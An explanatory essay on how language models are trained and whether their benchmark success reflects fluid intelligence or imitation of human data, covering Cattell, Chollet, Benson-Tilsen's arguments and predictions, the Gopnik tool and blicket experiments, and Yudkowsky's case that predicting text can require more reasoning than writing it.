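# Imitation of Human Knowledge and the Fluid Intelligence of AI Systems

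## How language models learn, and what fluid intelligence means

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The leading AI systems of 2026 are built on language models, and those models learned most of their abilities from text and demonstrations that people produced. Researchers disagree about what kind of intelligence this training has given them. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through new problems and learn new things without relying on stored knowledge of them. Crystallized intelligence is stored knowledge and practised skill. Knowing how much of a model's performance comes from each would help researchers estimate how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, is likely to arrive.

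Two systems can get the same score on a mathematics exam in different ways. One may have seen thousands of similar questions in training, so it recognizes each kind and applies the matching method. The other may never have seen questions of this kind and has to work out a method during the exam. Both can score 90%, because the examiner marks only the answers, and most answers can be reached in more than one way. A puzzle from the psychologist John Horn illustrates this. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe each, and half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? A pupil who has learned algebra writes x for the number of one-legged patients, adds their x shoes to the 100 − x shoes on the others, and gets 100. A child who has never seen an equation can get the same answer by noticing that the two-legged patients also average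 one shoe each.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) defines a skill as the ability to reach a specific goal under known conditions, and intelligence as the ability to create new skills for previously unknown conditions. By these definitions, stored skills can substitute for intelligence when all the conditions are known in advance. An examiner can tell the two examination candidates apart only by setting a question for which the practised one has no method.

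### Pretraining

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a network predicts the next token in a text trillions of times. Tokens are words or parts of words. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the network has learned, start at random values. For example, a program cuts the sentence "Water boils at a hundred degrees" into tokens. The network receives "Water" and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token, "boils". It does the same for "Water boils", where the next token is "at", and so on to the end of the sentence.

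An untrained network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives "degrees" a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000, for a penalty of about 10.8. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. By the time the network gives "degrees" a probability of 0.9, the penalty has fallen to about 0.1. The network could lower the penalty by storing the phrase, a fact about water, or a looser rule about which words follow numbers, and the procedure doesn't specify which.

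In pretraining, people supply the words, and developers choose which texts to include. The network generates only probabilities for the next word. Even after a bad guess, the next prediction continues from the word the author wrote. Pretraining is therefore a form of imitation learning, which means training a system to produce what a demonstrator would produce in the same situation.

Most companies keep their training data secret, so the best public view of the process comes from a model whose developers released everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely web text and academic papers. A shorter "midtraining" stage then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. These included some example instructions and some "thinking traces", which are step-by-step working written out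 before an answer. For the larger of the two model sizes, the whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 chips, including about 47 days for pretraining and its extensions.

Frontier models learn from human data and also from the output of older models, which themselves learned from people. Anthropic's *claude fable 5*, which describes a model the company released in June 2026, lists synthetic data, meaning text that a model generated, among the model's training material, alongside internet text and private datasets.

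### Instruction tuning and human feedback

Pretraining produces a base model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a model is generally not yet fit for practical use. Given a question, it may well continue with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, describes the base model's condition as "knowledge without behavior".

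Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model how to behave. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses token by token, much as in pretraining. The model still learns by imitation, from a narrower set of examples. People originally wrote the responses, but models increasingly write them. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, included synthetic examples with long thinking traces, so their model learned partly by imitating another model.

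In the next stage, training on human feedback, the model starts to learn from its own output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them. Developers use these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to answers people would prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its earlier version. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rankings, as the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains.

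So people set the standard for the answers the model produces. This training can have a large effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI system whose answers human judges preferred to those of much larger base models. Demonstrations and rankings of answers are unlikely to have taught InstructGPT more about the world than the larger models had learned from their text. More likely, this stage brings out abilities the model had already gained in pretraining.

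### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

For some problems, a program can check the answer, so people do not need to rank the model's responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, people supply problems and a way to check them, such as mathematics questions with known solutions or coding tasks with automatic tests. The model generates the solutions itself, so no human has to show it how to solve the problems. It might write sixteen attempts at one problem, of which the checker accepts three. The training program then makes the reasoning in those three more probable.

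The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called this the "de facto new major stage" of training in 2025. He observed that models "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. He also attributed most of that year's progress in capability to longer runs of this stage.

Reinforcement learning depends on the pretraining that comes before it. *What Broke & Why* notes that it "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". How much a model can learn this way depends on how often it already succeeds. If its chance of solving a problem on one attempt is 1%, sixteen attempts will include at least one success to reinforce about 15% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, sixteen attempts will almost always teach the model nothing. Pretraining largely sets those starting chances, and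 researchers dispute how far repeated rounds of reinforcement learning can carry a model beyond the human examples it began with.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence in people

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the terms "fluid" and "crystallized" in a 1943 paper on testing adults, and tested the distinction experimentally in 1963. Brown (2016) reproduces the original definitions in *Hebb and Cattell*. Fluid ability is a "purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations", whether the material is new or old. Crystallized ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". Fluid ability forms these habits, but they can then operate without it. Cattell added that every intelligence test measures a combination of the two, with fluid ability dominant in children and crystallized ability determining the peaks of adult performance.

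Brown argues from the correspondence that Cattell had adopted and renamed an idea of Donald Hebb's. Hebb had reached that idea by testing patients after brain surgery. One man, who had lost part of the right temporal lobe, scored well above average on language tests but below average on several tests that did not use language, and he failed one of those completely. Hebb remarked that the man's result on the standard intelligence test, together with his conversation, could easily have convinced an examiner that his intelligence was intact.

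In healthy people the two abilities are correlated, and Cattell's investment theory offers an explanation. According to the theory, people use fluid ability to learn, and so build up stored skill, or crystallized ability. Those with more fluid ability gain more from the same lessons, though interest, memory and opportunity also matter. After some years, a person's stored skill reflects how they have used their fluid ability. To look for this process, Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart. Pupils with higher fluid ability at the start did not make significantly larger gains in crystallized ability. Most of the earlier studies they review did find such an effect, but one found the reverse, and they judge the long-run evidence for investment theory and related theories "largely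 inconclusive".

The correlation is much better established than the explanation, and teachers and employers rely on the correlation. A high mark in chemistry is evidence that a student could also learn law, because people who learn a lot of chemistry in the usual number of school hours tend to be quick learners in general. The same mark would be weaker evidence if the student had spent forty years on the syllabus.

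François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made the same argument about machines. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses chess as its example. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general intelligence to learn it, and could have used it to learn something else. A chess program may have reached its level in a quite different way, in which case we can't infer from its skill at chess how well it would do at other tasks.

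Scores also correlate across language models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models and found a single general factor in their results on ten benchmarks, meaning that a model that does well on one tends to do well on the rest. This factor is not necessarily the machine counterpart of general intelligence, because training a bigger network on more text would raise all ten scores at once, whatever mixture of reasoning and stored skill produced them.

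Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models and eleven people some tests that psychologists use on patients. In one, the participant searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes already ruled out. People scored almost perfectly when they could see a list of their moves, and slightly worse when they had to remember them. Several models scored near zero on the harder picture version even with the full list. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1 when the researchers added a text description of what the picture already showed. The comparison is rough with so few people, but it is a good reason not to assume that a test measures the same thing in a model as in a person.

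### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet therefore defined intelligence by learning rather than by the resulting skill. A system's intelligence is "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks depart from what it has practised. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that neither could have anticipated, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Without controls for prior knowledge and experience, a developer can produce as much skill as desired by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data.

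ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* applies the definition in the ARC tests, which are puzzles that require very little prior knowledge. It also uses the term AGI to mean a system that learns as efficiently as humans do, which is not how most writers use it.

Chollet's definition is broader than Cattell's fluid ability because it also includes memory and the built-in assumptions that help a system learn. Chollet presents it as a useful definition and says others may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" can be reduced to it. That seems a fair objection to the definition as an account of what "intelligence" means. It weakens the point about evidence less, because that point requires only that skill differ from the ability to acquire it.

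The definition is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear what should count as the model's experience. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Chollet's formal scheme separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. In his example, a training algorithm for games is the learner, and the finished game-playing network is the product. On that view, the trillions of tokens of pretraining are a language model's experience, and its sample efficiency looks poor. But a finished model can also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. If pretraining counts as prior knowledge and only the prompt counts as experience, the same model may look very efficient. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree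 about the model's intelligence because they count different things as experience.

### Coverage and contamination

Coverage is how fully the training data contain examples of a task or similar tasks. It would be the most useful thing to know when interpreting a model's score, but outsiders cannot measure it for most commercial models.

Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, while the earlier Olmo 2, with the same number of weights, scored 0.9%. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the newer model scored lower, at 30.9% against 37.2%. The developers had put mathematics problems and long worked solutions into several stages of the newer model's training, and had trained it to write out its working before answering. The AIME gain could therefore come from better reasoning, better coverage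 of competition mathematics, or both, and the two scores are not enough to tell which.

Contamination is the extreme case, in which the training data contain the test questions or close copies of them. It can distort research as well as benchmark rankings. Ettinger and colleagues point to studies in which the earlier training data included the test, and reinforcement learning then raised scores just as much when the rewards were unrelated to whether the answers were correct. They released a set of reinforcement-learning problems from which they had removed any overlap with the earlier training data, so that others could study the method without this problem. Even without copies of a test in its training data, though, a model may have trained on thousands of similar tests.

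### The question and three answers to it

A language model learns mostly by imitating human work. How strongly does its success at a task suggest that it could also handle tasks its training did not cover, and learn them from about as little experience as a person needs?

How much a score should change an observer's estimate of a model's fluid intelligence depends on the probability of that score if the model has a lot of fluid intelligence, divided by its probability if the model has little. To use invented numbers, on an exam that the training data covers very well, a model with strong fluid intelligence might pass 95% of the time and a model with weak fluid intelligence 90% of the time. The ratio is 1.06, so a pass is almost no evidence of fluid intelligence. On an exam full of unfamiliar questions, the pass rates might be 70% and 5%, which gives a ratio of 14.

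People often fail to distinguish claims about imitation and fluid intelligence that need different support. One is that successful imitation shows much fluid intelligence. Its defenders have to argue that no system could reproduce human work so well without general reasoning, so the 90% in the example above is far too high. Another is that a model trained by imitation has little fluid intelligence. The human origin of the training data is not enough to show this, because a model with excellent reasoning could have been trained on the same data. Defenders of this claim need further evidence, such as failures on tasks that are new to the model and easy for people.

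The remaining claim is that imitation leaves the matter undecided, because either kind of model could have produced the scores. This is a claim about the evidence, so someone can hold it while suspecting that the model reasons very well, or very badly. It is also the easiest of the three claims to lose track of in an argument. A critic shows that a high score is weak evidence of fluid intelligence, then treats it as evidence that the model has little. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they cite a well-reasoned answer as proof of reasoning without asking how many such answers the training data contained.

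## The case that human data, not general reasoning, explains the performance

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI and existential risk, argues that language models perform well mainly because people had already done the thinking and written down the results. He set out the argument in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) and defended it in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written dialogue with the AI researcher Abram Demski. He told Demski that a trained model has a "tiny but nonzero" amount of fluid intelligence, after Demski attributed to him the view that it has none. But he thinks good performance is poor evidence of much more than that, and that without better evidence we shouldn't assume current methods are close to producing a general mind.

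He also uses a demanding definition of AGI. He means a system that affects the world the way humanity did, by figuring out how to figure things out and then using the results to build powerful things.

### The broken inference

Benson-Tilsen argues that the inference from sensible sentences to understanding is broken for language models. When a person talks sensibly about category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them, listeners are usually right to conclude that the person understands it. Such a speaker can also recognize the structure in an unfamiliar setting, and can add a property to the definition or remove one and sense which facts still hold. Benson-Tilsen calls this having "intuitive physics" for the mathematical objects.

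A simpler notion illustrates his point. In mathematics, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, and going through C can never make the trip shorter. Suppose we measure distance by driving time in a town full of one-way streets. Someone who understands the definition can see that the two directions may now take different times, but that a detour still can't be faster than the quickest route. Someone who has only memorized the definition may recite it just as well but be unable to work this out. People who can recite a definition can usually apply it too, but a network that learned to predict the sentences may have acquired both abilities in another way, much as Chollet said of chess programs.

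Benson-Tilsen traces the problem to the tasks developers train models on, which take little time, can be scored clearly, and come with many recorded examples. He thinks a better sign of understanding is work such as revising a concept over several years, which has none of those features. He also suggests that text misleads people more than pictures do. In his view, the image generator Stable Diffusion is about as impressive as a language model, but people are used to computers producing intricate images and not intricate prose.

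Although Demski expects AGI much sooner than Benson-Tilsen does, he gave an example that supports Benson-Tilsen's view. Demski had used a language model as an interactive textbook on category theory and found no flaw in its explanations, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the ideas in a way that textbooks don't. This is one person's experience with models from 2025 or earlier, and Demski had not tried the same conversation with models trained to reason at length.

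### The missing update

Some people who saw language models hold conversations and explain proofs concluded that the models must have a good deal of general intelligence. Benson-Tilsen agrees that they should have moved toward that view, but he says they should also have concluded that conversation and explanation require less general intelligence than anyone had thought. He calls this second conclusion the missing update. Demski accepts something like it, and recalls expecting that a machine this fluent would also have much more "actual understanding".

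Probability theory requires both revisions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has high fluid intelligence, and a 50% chance that a certain task requires fluid intelligence rather than just stored skill. A model with high fluid intelligence passes 95% of the time in either case. A model with low fluid intelligence passes 5% of the time if the task requires fluid intelligence, and 80% of the time if stored skill is enough.

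In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such situations, the model has much fluid intelligence in 200 and passes in 190 of those. In the other 800 it has little. It passes in 20 of the 400 where the task requires fluid intelligence and in 320 of the 400 where stored skill is enough. Of the 530 total passes, the model has much fluid intelligence in 190, or 36%, and the task requires fluid intelligence in only 115, or 22%.

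So a pass should raise the observer's estimate that the model has fluid intelligence from 20% to 36%, and lower the estimate that the task requires it from 50% to 22%. Someone who was already certain that the task requires fluid intelligence would instead raise the first estimate to 83%. That is roughly the mistake Benson-Tilsen has in mind. Its size depends on how sure people were about the task beforehand and whether they had good reason to be.

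### How coverage changes the evidence

The observer could do better by finding out whether the training data covered the task. Keep the invented 20% starting estimate, and assume that a model with little fluid intelligence passes well-covered tasks 80% of the time and uncovered ones 5% of the time. After a pass on a well-covered task, the probability that the model has much fluid intelligence is

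0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.83 ≈ 23%.

For an uncovered task, replacing the 0.80 pass rate with 0.05 gives 0.19 / 0.23, or about 83%. The same method gives the estimates after a failure.

| Illustrative task | Pass rate with much fluid intelligence | Pass rate with little | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 95% | 80% | 23% | 6% |
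| Not covered | 95% | 5% | 83% | 1% |

An observer who had reached 83% confidence that a system has fluid intelligence should drop to 23% on learning that the training data covered the task after all. This is still slightly above the initial 20%, because coverage weakens the evidence for fluid intelligence but is not evidence against it.

Passing many exams may not make up for the weakness of each pass as evidence, because the passes are unlikely to be independent. Ten independent passes on well-covered tasks would raise the estimate from 20% to about 58%. But if a model with little fluid intelligence passes one exam because its training data are full of exams, it will probably pass the other nine for the same reason.

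Some tests use questions that are unlikely to have appeared in training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes one called First Proof, held in February 2026. Mathematicians chose ten such questions, all research-level, and entrants had a week to answer them with their AI models. The models solved over half, with varying degrees of autonomy.

If a model with little fluid intelligence had only a 5% chance of doing that well, First Proof would be strong evidence of fluid intelligence. A follower of Benson-Tilsen could reply that a question may be new while the methods that answer it are all in the literature, so the chance was more like 40%. The estimate would then rise from 20% to only about 37%. Nobody knows the right figure. To measure it, researchers would need a system with all the stored knowledge of a leading model but, by some independent test,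 little fluid intelligence.

### Ideas worked out and ideas copied

In the dialogue, Benson-Tilsen describes the missing ability by separating two ways of getting an idea. People have an idea "originarily" when they work it out for themselves, and non-originarily when they copy it. Someone can have an idea originarily even if another person had it first. Newton and Leibniz, for example, both had the idea of calculus originarily because each worked it out himself.

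Benson-Tilsen uses the concept of a chair as an example. Children mostly learn to think about chairs on their own, he argues, and then connect that concept to the word "chair". Language models instead start from text by people who already had the concept. He describes the models' concepts as fixed and partial. A model can combine them in new ways and draw new conclusions from them, up to a point, but it can't rework them to fit a new setting as a person would. More training gives the model more partial concepts, but each one takes a great deal of data. He doubts that continual training with methods like today's would change this.

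Demski objected that models already learn some concepts for themselves. He cited an experiment in which a model was given only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function and could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only attached a label to elements it already had. That is plausible, since a large body of training code would contain most of the parts of a simple function. But people also build their ideas from older ones, and Benson-Tilsen gives no rule for how much building makes an idea originary, so two people can classify the same result differently.

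Benson-Tilsen argues that text wouldn't teach this ability because "the discovery process isn't trained." Mathematicians publish proofs, but they usually tidy up, reorder or leave out the process that led to them. Readers don't see the false starts, the combinations of ideas that lasted a few seconds, or the small habits of mind that made the author drop them. He names George Pólya, Jacques Hadamard and Mikhail Gromov as rare exceptions who wrote about how mathematicians think, but he doubts that even they could have written down most of it.

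This seems right as a description of published mathematics, but what it implies for a learner is less clear. A network that has to predict the next line of a proof might develop something like the unwritten process because that reduces its errors. Demski believes something close to this. The argument also applies mainly to pretraining. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model some practice at searching, including false starts, that no human author had to write down.

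### The missing-algorithms premise

Poor evidence of general intelligence would matter less if general intelligence were easy to produce. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is hard, and his dialogue with Demski contains a compact version of the reasoning:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A computer doesn't embody those ideas by default, any more than a pile of steel is a bridge.
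3. No strong body of evidence shows that researchers have all or most of them.
4. So we should be quite uncertain about when AGI will arrive, and spread our estimates over a long period.

The ideas Benson-Tilsen has in mind are about as big as gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors), search, or the concept of a probability distribution. He expects more of them to be necessary partly because of how evolution produced human minds. A genetic change may affect thoughts that last half a second or projects that last five years, and natural selection acts on both because it depends on how the whole animal does over its life. In AI development, he argues, most of the feedback comes from short tasks. Developers also test their ideas in small training runs before they pay for a large one, so they mostly notice problems that show up in small runs. He therefore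 expects AI systems to be very good at short, easily scored tasks but to have little ability to develop an understanding over years.

A common reply is based on the "bitter lesson" of AI researcher Richard Sutton, who observed that general methods using more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a particular subject. Some people conclude that computing power is all that matters, but Benson-Tilsen points out that somebody still has to find the general methods.

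He argues similarly that having one useful form of self-play doesn't give researchers the most powerful form. A program that plays a board game against its own copy never runs out of data, so self-play may seem to avoid the limits of human text. But children at play and species in competition learn from one another in a much richer way.

Demski compared AI progress to water rising behind a dam, already several feet deep after years of being under an inch. Benson-Tilsen added a second dam upstream to represent the use of human data. Engineers had recently opened this dam all the way, which made the water rise quickly, and they couldn't open it any further. If human data explains the recent rise, he argued, nobody should expect the rise to continue at the same rate, though other streams might still feed the reservoir.

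By then another source may already have been contributing, the longer runs of reinforcement learning that Karpathy credited with most of the progress of 2025. Developers can lengthen those runs without collecting more human text. That doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen, who allowed for other sources, but it weakens the argument that the rise must slow when human text runs out.

The argument depends most on the premise that there is no strong evidence that researchers already have the ideas needed for AGI. Anyone who takes the models' performance at face value will see it as such evidence, so the premise needs the support of the broken inference and the missing update. Even with that support, the premise is only that evidence is missing, and nobody has shown whether researchers have the ideas. Benson-Tilsen believes that some are missing, but "not super strongly". He doesn't know how many, which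 is why his estimates for AGI cover decades. Demski agrees that AGI will take new ideas but expects them to be easier to find than Benson-Tilsen does.

### Large models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), a group of social scientists and statisticians, reach a similar view of language models in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that people should stop debating how intelligent these models are as agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. In a market, for example, a buyer doesn't need to know about a failed harvest or a port strike, because the price usefully summarizes the effects of both, leaving out most of the detail.

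Farrell and colleagues describe a large model as a summary of this kind, made from a vast body of human text and pictures. People can also use it to rearrange what it summarizes, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors. They say that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers. One of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". He and the political scientist Henry Farrell wrote about the idea again in *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

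Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones, because developers design the models to reproduce patterns in that data well on average. They also say that making the models bigger will not turn them into intelligent agents. But they see no reason in principle why some other artificial system couldn't become one, by perceiving a changing world, acting on it, and revising its picture of the world as evidence comes in.

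That account fits pretraining and human feedback well, since people supply the text and the ratings, but it fits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards less well. When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the result depends on whether the program works, not on what people have written about such programs. Farrell and colleagues' only comment on the newer reasoning models is that these regularly begin from dialogue with their human users. That is true, but it doesn't show that what the models learn from running code is a summary of human culture.

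### Experiments on imitation and innovation

The psychologist Alison Gopnik had already tested the idea with two colleagues. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) defines imitation as passing on existing knowledge and skill, and innovation as producing new knowledge through contact with a changing world. Imitation allows for some novelty. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Innovation requires inferences that go further beyond what the learner has seen.

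In one experiment, Yiu and colleagues tested how 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models choose tools. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler belongs with compasses, but the teapot works because its base is round. In a separate imitation task, participants saw the same objects and said which went best with a compass. The researchers gave each model every problem six times, with the options in a different order each time.

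| Participants | Imitation: chose the associated object | Innovation: chose the object that works |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

All five models did worse at innovation than at imitation, as the researchers had predicted. Random guessing among three objects would be right a third of the time, but the lowest scorer, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, was right only 8.9% of the time. Something was drawing it to the wrong answer, most likely the association between rulers and compasses. GPT-4, a later model from the same company, scored 75.9%. It was clearly behind the adults, but its gap to the children was less than two standard errors, too small to be confident about. So if the experiment found a limit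 on what models can learn from human data, that limit was already rising in 2023.

The other experiment used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks or combinations of blocks are on it. The machine and the word "blicket" are inventions, so children can't rely on what adults have told them. Four-year-olds tried out blocks, discovered how the machine worked and turned it on. Yiu and colleagues then described to several language models what the children had done and seen, and asked which blocks were blickets. The models failed to work out the general rule.

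The comparison was not quite even, because the children chose their own experiments and the models only read about them. But programs that learned by reinforcement also struggled, even though they could act and had far more training than the children. The researchers also encountered contamination, since some models cited the team's earlier papers on blickets as the source of their answers.

These results describe the models of 2023 and are weak evidence about those of 2026. Yiu and colleagues' rule for interpreting such tests is less dated. If a model trained only on language can reproduce an ability, they take this to suggest that imitation is enough to develop it. If it can't, they take the ability to require innovation. The rule gives them no reason to update their view when a model succeeds, which makes their position hard to test. If a later model reliably picks the teapot, the rule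 implies that choosing teapots needed only imitation, not that the model innovated.

### What would count against the view

Benson-Tilsen's argument has the same weakness. Whenever a model succeeds at something new, he can say that the data covered it or that it never required much general intelligence. Demski compares this to "god of the gaps" reasoning, in which creativity is always whatever AI can't do yet. With the probabilities above, a critic who raises the pass rate for a model with little fluid intelligence to 95% after every success will stay at 20% no matter how many tests the model passes.

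The remedy is to commit to predictions beforehand, and Benson-Tilsen has made some. In comments on *Views on when AGI comes*, and again in the dialogue, he listed three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- come up with many mathematical concepts on their own, about as interesting and relevant to mathematicians as the concepts that human mathematicians produce;
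- do insightful science on their own;
- perform at the level of current models with 300 times less training data.

A reader suggested a further test, in which a system that had never seen any human mathematics would start from only the basic axioms of set theory and solve more than 95% of the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would be "really crazy to see" and would probably mean that the system could invent interesting concepts. He was much less sure what a score of 25% would mean, because many problems have a large "algebraic" part that a machine can work through without new concepts, and he can't always tell in advance how large that part is.

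Benson-Tilsen gave these answers with some reluctance. Benchmarks tend to consist of short, clearly scored tasks in a standard format, and he thinks those tasks reveal the least about general intelligence. He also points out that people often make sound judgements without a precise test, as when a court decides whether a defendant acted intentionally. That is fair, but a court hears both sides before it decides, and in this dispute the two sides judge the same behaviour differently.

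Farrell and colleagues don't offer a comparable list. They name abilities an intelligent agent would have, such as building new models of the world and designing new goals, but say flatly that language models are not such agents and that scaling won't change this. The tool and blicket experiments are the most testable part of their position, provided researchers decide beforehand what a success would mean.

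The mathematical results of 2026 have begun to test Benson-Tilsen's predictions. After AI systems had solved some of the open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, a reader asked Benson-Tilsen whether this had changed his mind. He said it had changed very little, though he hadn't evaluated the results. He argued that proving something new is a broader category than inventing a concept that mathematicians find interesting. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians started taking many concepts from the models' reasoning and using them in further theory. This is consistent with his predictions, since solving open problems was never on his list. But he added that new and interesting concepts might also turn out to be a poor category, and that models might find some without having come much closer to general intelligence. If he used that qualification whenever a model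 produced such a concept, the prediction would no longer test his view.

Benson-Tilsen's prediction about training data is harder to reinterpret, because anyone with access to a training set can count the words in it. For a model like Olmo 3, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 300 times less would be about 20 billion. He later said that he should perhaps have written 1,000 or 3,000 times, and that he meant to compare with ten times the number of books a smart, well-read person has read by forty. He excludes training a small model on the internal activity of a large one, since the small model would then inherit what the large one had learned from all its data. If a model matched today's best with that little data and without this shortcut, it would be hard to attribute its success to coverage.

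## The case that predicting human text builds general reasoning

Benson-Tilsen's view holds only if a network can reproduce human work without doing much of the reasoning behind it. Some researchers think that the better a network reproduces the work, the harder it is to do so without that reasoning. Pretraining requires a network to predict text, which can be harder than writing it.

### Why prediction can be harder than writing

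In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) explains why training a model on human text doesn't necessarily limit it to the intelligence of the people who wrote the text, although many people assume it does. Yudkowsky is best known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. GPT is OpenAI's name for its series of language models.

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Suppose a line reads "3233, 53, 61". Its author picked 53 and 61 and multiplied them. A network reads the line from left to right, so it has to predict 53 from 3233. One way to do that is to divide 3233 by each prime in turn, which takes sixteen divisions, while the author needed only one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits almost instantly,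 but finding the primes from their product is so hard that much of the encryption on the internet has relied on that difficulty.

A network that can't factor the product has to guess the digits of the first prime. If it gives all ten digits the same probability, its penalty is about 2.3 per digit, while a network that can factor has a penalty near zero. So training still has a penalty to reduce long after the network has learned everything the author needed to know.

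Yudkowsky uses the list to show that predicting text may require abilities that the writer didn't need, though he doesn't expect language models to factor large numbers. He thinks the same is true of ordinary text. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a network has to predict the outcome of an experiment, which the researchers learned by running it.

AGI Friday's newsletter essay *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) makes this case with a medical example. Doctors facing a new disease note that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. They can write down what they see without understanding the disease. A network that has to predict the fever can start with the loose association between coughs and fevers, but according to the essay, it eventually has to build a theory of the disease to keep improving.

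Predicting mistakes can also take more knowledge than making them. A pupil can get 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 just by adding the numerators and adding the denominators. To predict that answer, a network has to work out what kind of pupil is writing and which mistake such pupils make. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who can act out a character's mistakes without being prone to them herself.

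### What training actually finds

These examples concern what perfect prediction would require, and no real network predicts perfectly. In a comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky explained that he was answering the argument that imitating human text can't make a system smarter than the text. His examples are enough to refute that argument, but they don't show how much reasoning a network acquires by the time its training stops.

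The AI researcher Paul Christiano used a variant of rock paper scissors to make this point in a reply to Yudkowsky. Each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, so the game is, in one sense, harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games may be choosing at random, so we can't infer what such a program has learned from how hard it is to play perfectly.

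Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, added that networks have limited resources and must use them sparingly. He noted that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and we can't infer much about their minds from how hard that is. A network likewise gains little by modelling a writer's random slips. But the most efficient way to predict systematic errors may be to go through the same process that led the writer to make them.

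In the bat farmer's case, a network could predict fairly well with a table of which symptoms tend to follow which. Training would favour a theory of the disease only if the theory lowered the penalty more than a bigger table would, and if the training procedure could find it. In his dialogue with Benson-Tilsen, Demski likewise accepts that he has to show that the important parts of human thinking are within reach of the networks developers can build and are favoured by the training data. He doesn't believe that a somewhat larger model would predict authors by simulating their brains.

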